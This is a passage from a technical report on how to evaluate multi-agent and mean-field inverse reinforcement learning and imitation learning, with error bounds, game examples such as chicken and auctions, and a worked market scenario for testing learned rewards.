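They then work out how large the gap can be if the learned policy is slightly wrong. Let ε be the largest policy error at any step, H the number of steps, r_max the largest reward in the demonstrators' crowd, and L_r how strongly the reward responds to the crowd. If the crowd doesn't affect transitions, the gap is at most

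H² (r_max + 2L_r) ε

With 50 steps, ε = 0.01 and the other two values equal to 1, the bound is 75. If the learner instead matches how often each state and action occurs, with the same error of 0.01 at each step, the bound is 1.5.

Imitation is harder when the crowd affects transitions, as traffic does. A small mistake changes the crowd, which changes where everyone goes next, which changes the crowd again. If L_P measures how strongly transitions respond to the crowd, the bound for cloning becomes

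(H² r_max + 2(1 + L_P)ᴴ (L_r + r_max)/L_P²) ε

which grows exponentially with the length of the game. Methods that hold the recorded crowd fixed during training, as MFIRL and MF-AIRL do, get no better than an exponential bound. Ramponi and colleagues propose letting the imitators generate their own crowd and comparing that with the recorded one. The bound then grows only with H². These are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that errors must grow this fast.

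### A small gap after a collapse

Ramponi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that has a good state and a bad one. Everyone starts in the good state, which gives a reward of 0. The bad state gives −1 per step, and nobody can leave it. An agent in the good state can act carefully or carelessly, and careless agents always fall into the bad state. In one version, careful agents fall with a probability equal to the share of the population already in the bad state. The demonstrators are always careful, so nobody falls.

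Suppose an imitator is careless 1 per cent of the time, and the game lasts 25 steps. The damage depends on who else is imitating:

| Measure | Crowd doesn't affect transitions | Crowd affects transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to one imitator among demonstrators | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Loss to each agent if everyone imitates | 2.8 | 18.6 |
| Nash imitation gap | 2.8 | 0.19 |

When the crowd affects each agent, only 28 per cent of imitators are still in the good state after seven steps. A single agent gains only 0.19 by deviating, because even if it is always careful, the others soon pull it out of the good state.

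Ramponi and colleagues' formula for the gap in this game gives 18.6, but this is the loss relative to the demonstrators, because they assume that a careful agent would never fall. By their own definition, the gap is 0.19. Their experiment shows that small errors can ruin a population's return, but not that the errors increase the incentive to deviate.

Cooperation can break down completely even when the Nash imitation gap is near zero, so a test also has to measure the return of a population made up entirely of learned agents.

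In *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) study populations that face random shocks. They distinguish whether a learned policy is close to an equilibrium when everyone uses it from how well a single imitator does among the demonstrators. Good performance by a single imitator is easier to guarantee, and the bound for behavioral cloning doesn't require rewards or transitions to change smoothly with the population. But a policy that earns a high return among demonstrators can still have a large Nash imitation gap, meaning that it is far from an equilibrium when everyone uses it.

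They report both quantities, and also divide each by the demonstrators' return so that different games can be compared. The fraction can mislead, because adding a constant to every reward changes it without changing the behaviour. In the game above, the demonstrators' return is zero, so the fraction is undefined. Dividing instead by the difference between the demonstrators' return and the return from random play would avoid these problems, as long as the two returns differ.

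### Meeting new partners

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) shows how a learned game can have the correct equilibrium but misrepresent how the players' interests conflict. The paper's method, IESAR, learns each player's reward separately while holding the other players' recorded behaviour fixed.

One test is the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight and crash. In the demonstrations, the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight.

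IESAR inferred that the first driver gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight. The second gets −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight. The learned behaviour matches the demonstrations exactly, and neither driver could gain by deviating under the true rewards. But the learned game contains no conflict, because each driver gets what they want. IESAR's reward depended only on a driver's own action here, so it could not have represented the conflict. The stag hunt example in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows the same kind of error.

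Pairing each driver with a new partner would reveal the flaw. If the first driver met someone who swerved, that driver would still swerve under the learned reward and get 0 instead of the 1 earned by going straight. The second driver would crash into anyone else who went straight and get −10, when swerving would have limited the loss to −1.

Fu and colleagues call a reward player-agnostic if, against every set of opponents, the most a player can earn is nearly the same under the learned and true rewards. This definition doesn't quite capture their idea. Suppose the true reward is 1 for left and 0 for right, and the learner infers the reverse. The most the player can earn is 1 in both cases, so the learned reward meets the definition, even though a player maximizing it would choose the wrong action. It would be better to find the best action under the learned reward and measure how much less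 it earns, under the true reward, than the best action available.

Their auction experiment comes closer to this. Four bidders competed for one item, and the winner paid the highest bid. After learning from the recorded bids, the researchers lowered the average value that the other three bidders put on the item by 1 and measured the first bidder's payoff:

| How the first bidder chose its bids | Original auction | Weaker opponents |
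|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward learned as a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Reward with only the bidder's average valuation unknown | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network did no better than the copy against new opponents. The last method did well because the researchers had already built knowledge of how auctions work into it.

Without the copying baseline, the neural network's result would look like partial success. The baseline is useful even when the conditions stay the same. In Keep-Away, a game where one player tries to reach a landmark and another blocks it, the most a player could gain by deviating was 0.032 with copying, 0.033 with the adversarial method MA-GAIL, 0.067 with IESAR and 41.3 with random play. Copying alone was enough to pass this test, so passing it is no evidence that a method has learned what the players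 want.

These scores are also only as reliable as the search for deviations. IESAR's first player earned −6.5 on average, compared with −3.8 for the demonstrator, yet the search found almost no gain from deviating. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on the algorithm that looks for better policies.

### MFIRL and the social optimum

Chen and colleagues scored MFIRL by comparing the social optima under the learned and true rewards, even in INVEST, MALWARE and rock-paper-scissors, where the demonstrators were selfish. They chose this measure partly because all social optima of a game have the same return, while its equilibria can have different returns.

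This tests whether a reward learned from competition can predict what the same agents would do if they cooperated. The result is useful, but it doesn't show whether the reward also reproduces the competition, because a learned reward can pass one test and fail the other.

In the two-road game, selfish drivers put 60 per cent of traffic on the first road, and the social optimum is 30 per cent. Suppose a learned reward includes a toll of 0.3 on the first road, with the money shared equally among all drivers:

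- The first road gives −x − 0.3 + 0.3x.
- The second road gives −0.6 + 0.3x.

The toll and the refund cancel in the average, so this reward has the same societal reward and social optimum as the true one. It would get a perfect score on the policy, the flow and the return. But its equilibrium puts only 30 per cent of drivers on the first road, so someone who trusted it would conclude that selfish drivers need no toll.

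Conversely, a reward can reproduce every equilibrium and still do poorly under this scoring if it leaves out a harm that falls on everyone equally. So a poor score in INVEST wouldn't necessarily mean that MFIRL had failed to learn how firms compete.

If there are several equilibria, the test should still include them, either by comparing all of them or by specifying where the population starts and how agents adjust. The later MF-AIRL experiments did use equilibria, but the learned agents only had to respond to the true new crowd, not produce a crowd of their own.

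### Tests for the market

The market is small enough to try all these checks. Suppose that four methods have learned from traders who went 80 per cent of the time:

- **Crowding only** gives 6.4 − 5x for a stall.
- **Company only** gives 3x for a stall, so more stalls are always better.
- **Shared harm** has the true rewards but also subtracts 2x from every trader, including those at home.
- **The copy** sends each trader to the market with a probability of 80 per cent, whatever happens.

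A trader at home gets 2.4 under the first two rewards. In every test except the copy, traders gradually switch to whichever option is better. The table gives the share of traders who end up at the market.

| Test | True reward | Crowding only | Company only | Shared harm | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Start at 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
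| Start at 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| A flood turns back three in four of those who set out | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newcomers who always come replace 35% of traders, and the rest start at home | 80% | 80% | 35% | 80% | 87% |
| Social optimum | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Average reward lost at 80%, compared with the optimum | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.60 | – |

The first row is the usual check against the demonstrations, which every reward passes. The reward with no competition fails when the start is 90 per cent, and the one with no cooperation fails when it is 20 per cent. The flood tests the same thing by changing the transitions so that the market stays below the 30 per cent it needs to survive.

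The strength of the flood matters because a change in conditions can expose a wrong reward only if that reward and the true one predict different outcomes. If the flood turned back only a quarter of those who set out, everyone would set out and 75 per cent would arrive. The crowding-only reward predicts this correctly, so the milder flood would not expose its error. It would expose the company-only reward, which values a stall at no more than 2.25 in such a market and so predicts that everyone stays at home.

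Replacing some traders shows whether the others adjust. The copy fails this test because the original traders keep coming at the same rate and overcrowd the market. But the difference is only 7 percentage points. With 100 traders choosing independently, one week's share would have a standard error of about 4 points, so an observer would need to average over several weeks.

The test could also vary how much the group's members care about each other, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did with the AI partners in their kitchen experiment. If every trader gave the others' rewards the same weight as their own, the true reward would predict 60 per cent, the social optimum. Intermediate levels of altruism would give results between the two predictions.

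Another test is to pair learned agents with original ones, but the result depends on the crowd. A trader with the crowding-only reward loses nothing in the recorded crowd, where both options give the same reward. If all the original traders were at home, that trader would set up alone and get 0 instead of 2.4. Zhang and colleagues tried such a pairing in Simple Push. MA-UITD's adversary scored 0.59 against an original opponent, compared with 0.72 for the original adversary. With continuous actions, it scored −2.29, compared with −0.06.

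The shared-harm reward passes every test of behaviour because the harm never affects a selfish trader's choice, so only checking the social optimum can detect it. The crowding-only reward gives the wrong optimum and overstates the loss from selfishness, at 0.80 instead of 0.36.

Comparing these losses requires the learned reward to have the right scale. We can avoid this requirement by applying the optimum of each learned reward and measuring the result under the true reward. The true optimum raises the average from 2.40 to 2.76, and the crowding-only optimum raises it to 2.56. The shared-harm optimum is to close the market, which leaves the average at 2.40, while the company-only optimum is for everyone to go to the market, which lowers it to 1.00.

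### Without the true reward

The reward functions of real traders are unknown, so a test on their data cannot use correlations with the true reward, distances from it, the exact return, the Nash imitation gap or the social optimum. Zhang and colleagues likewise could not use most of their simulation scores in their work with mice.

Tests that compare predicted and actual behaviour still work. An observer can leave out the weeks after a flood, a holiday or the arrival of newcomers, fit the reward to the other weeks, and predict behaviour in the missing ones. A policy that copies the observed behaviour should predict the same weeks for comparison. Researchers working with mice could put two leaders together and see whether the learned rewards predict what happens better than a copied policy does.

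It also helps to count cooperative and competitive acts separately, as the Gems appendix does. This requires defining each independently of the learned reward, for example by whether a gem is joint or private. Taking a stall is harder to classify, because it can help or hurt the others depending on how many there are.

We can calculate how much the demonstrators could gain under the learned reward by deviating from their demonstrated behaviour. A large gain shows that the reward doesn't explain that behaviour, but a small gain proves little, because a constant reward gives a gain of zero whatever the demonstrators do. We can also use STARC to compare rewards learned from two halves of the data. If the rewards differ a lot, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because the learning method made the same mistake on both halves.

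Measured payoffs make more tests possible. If traders share their accounts, an observer can ask a random sample to switch places for a day and see whether they earn more. This estimates the monetary gain from deviating, which is informative to the extent that traders care about money. To find the social optimum and detect harm that the traders share, the observer would also need accounts from weeks with very different numbers of stalls, including accounts from the traders who stayed at home.

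When only behaviour can be observed, the most useful step may be to look for rewards that fit the data equally well but make different predictions. In the market example, the true reward and the crowding-only reward differ most when few traders are present. If the market closes for a month and reopens with 20 per cent of its stalls, the crowding-only reward predicts that it will fill up again, while the true reward predicts that it will empty.
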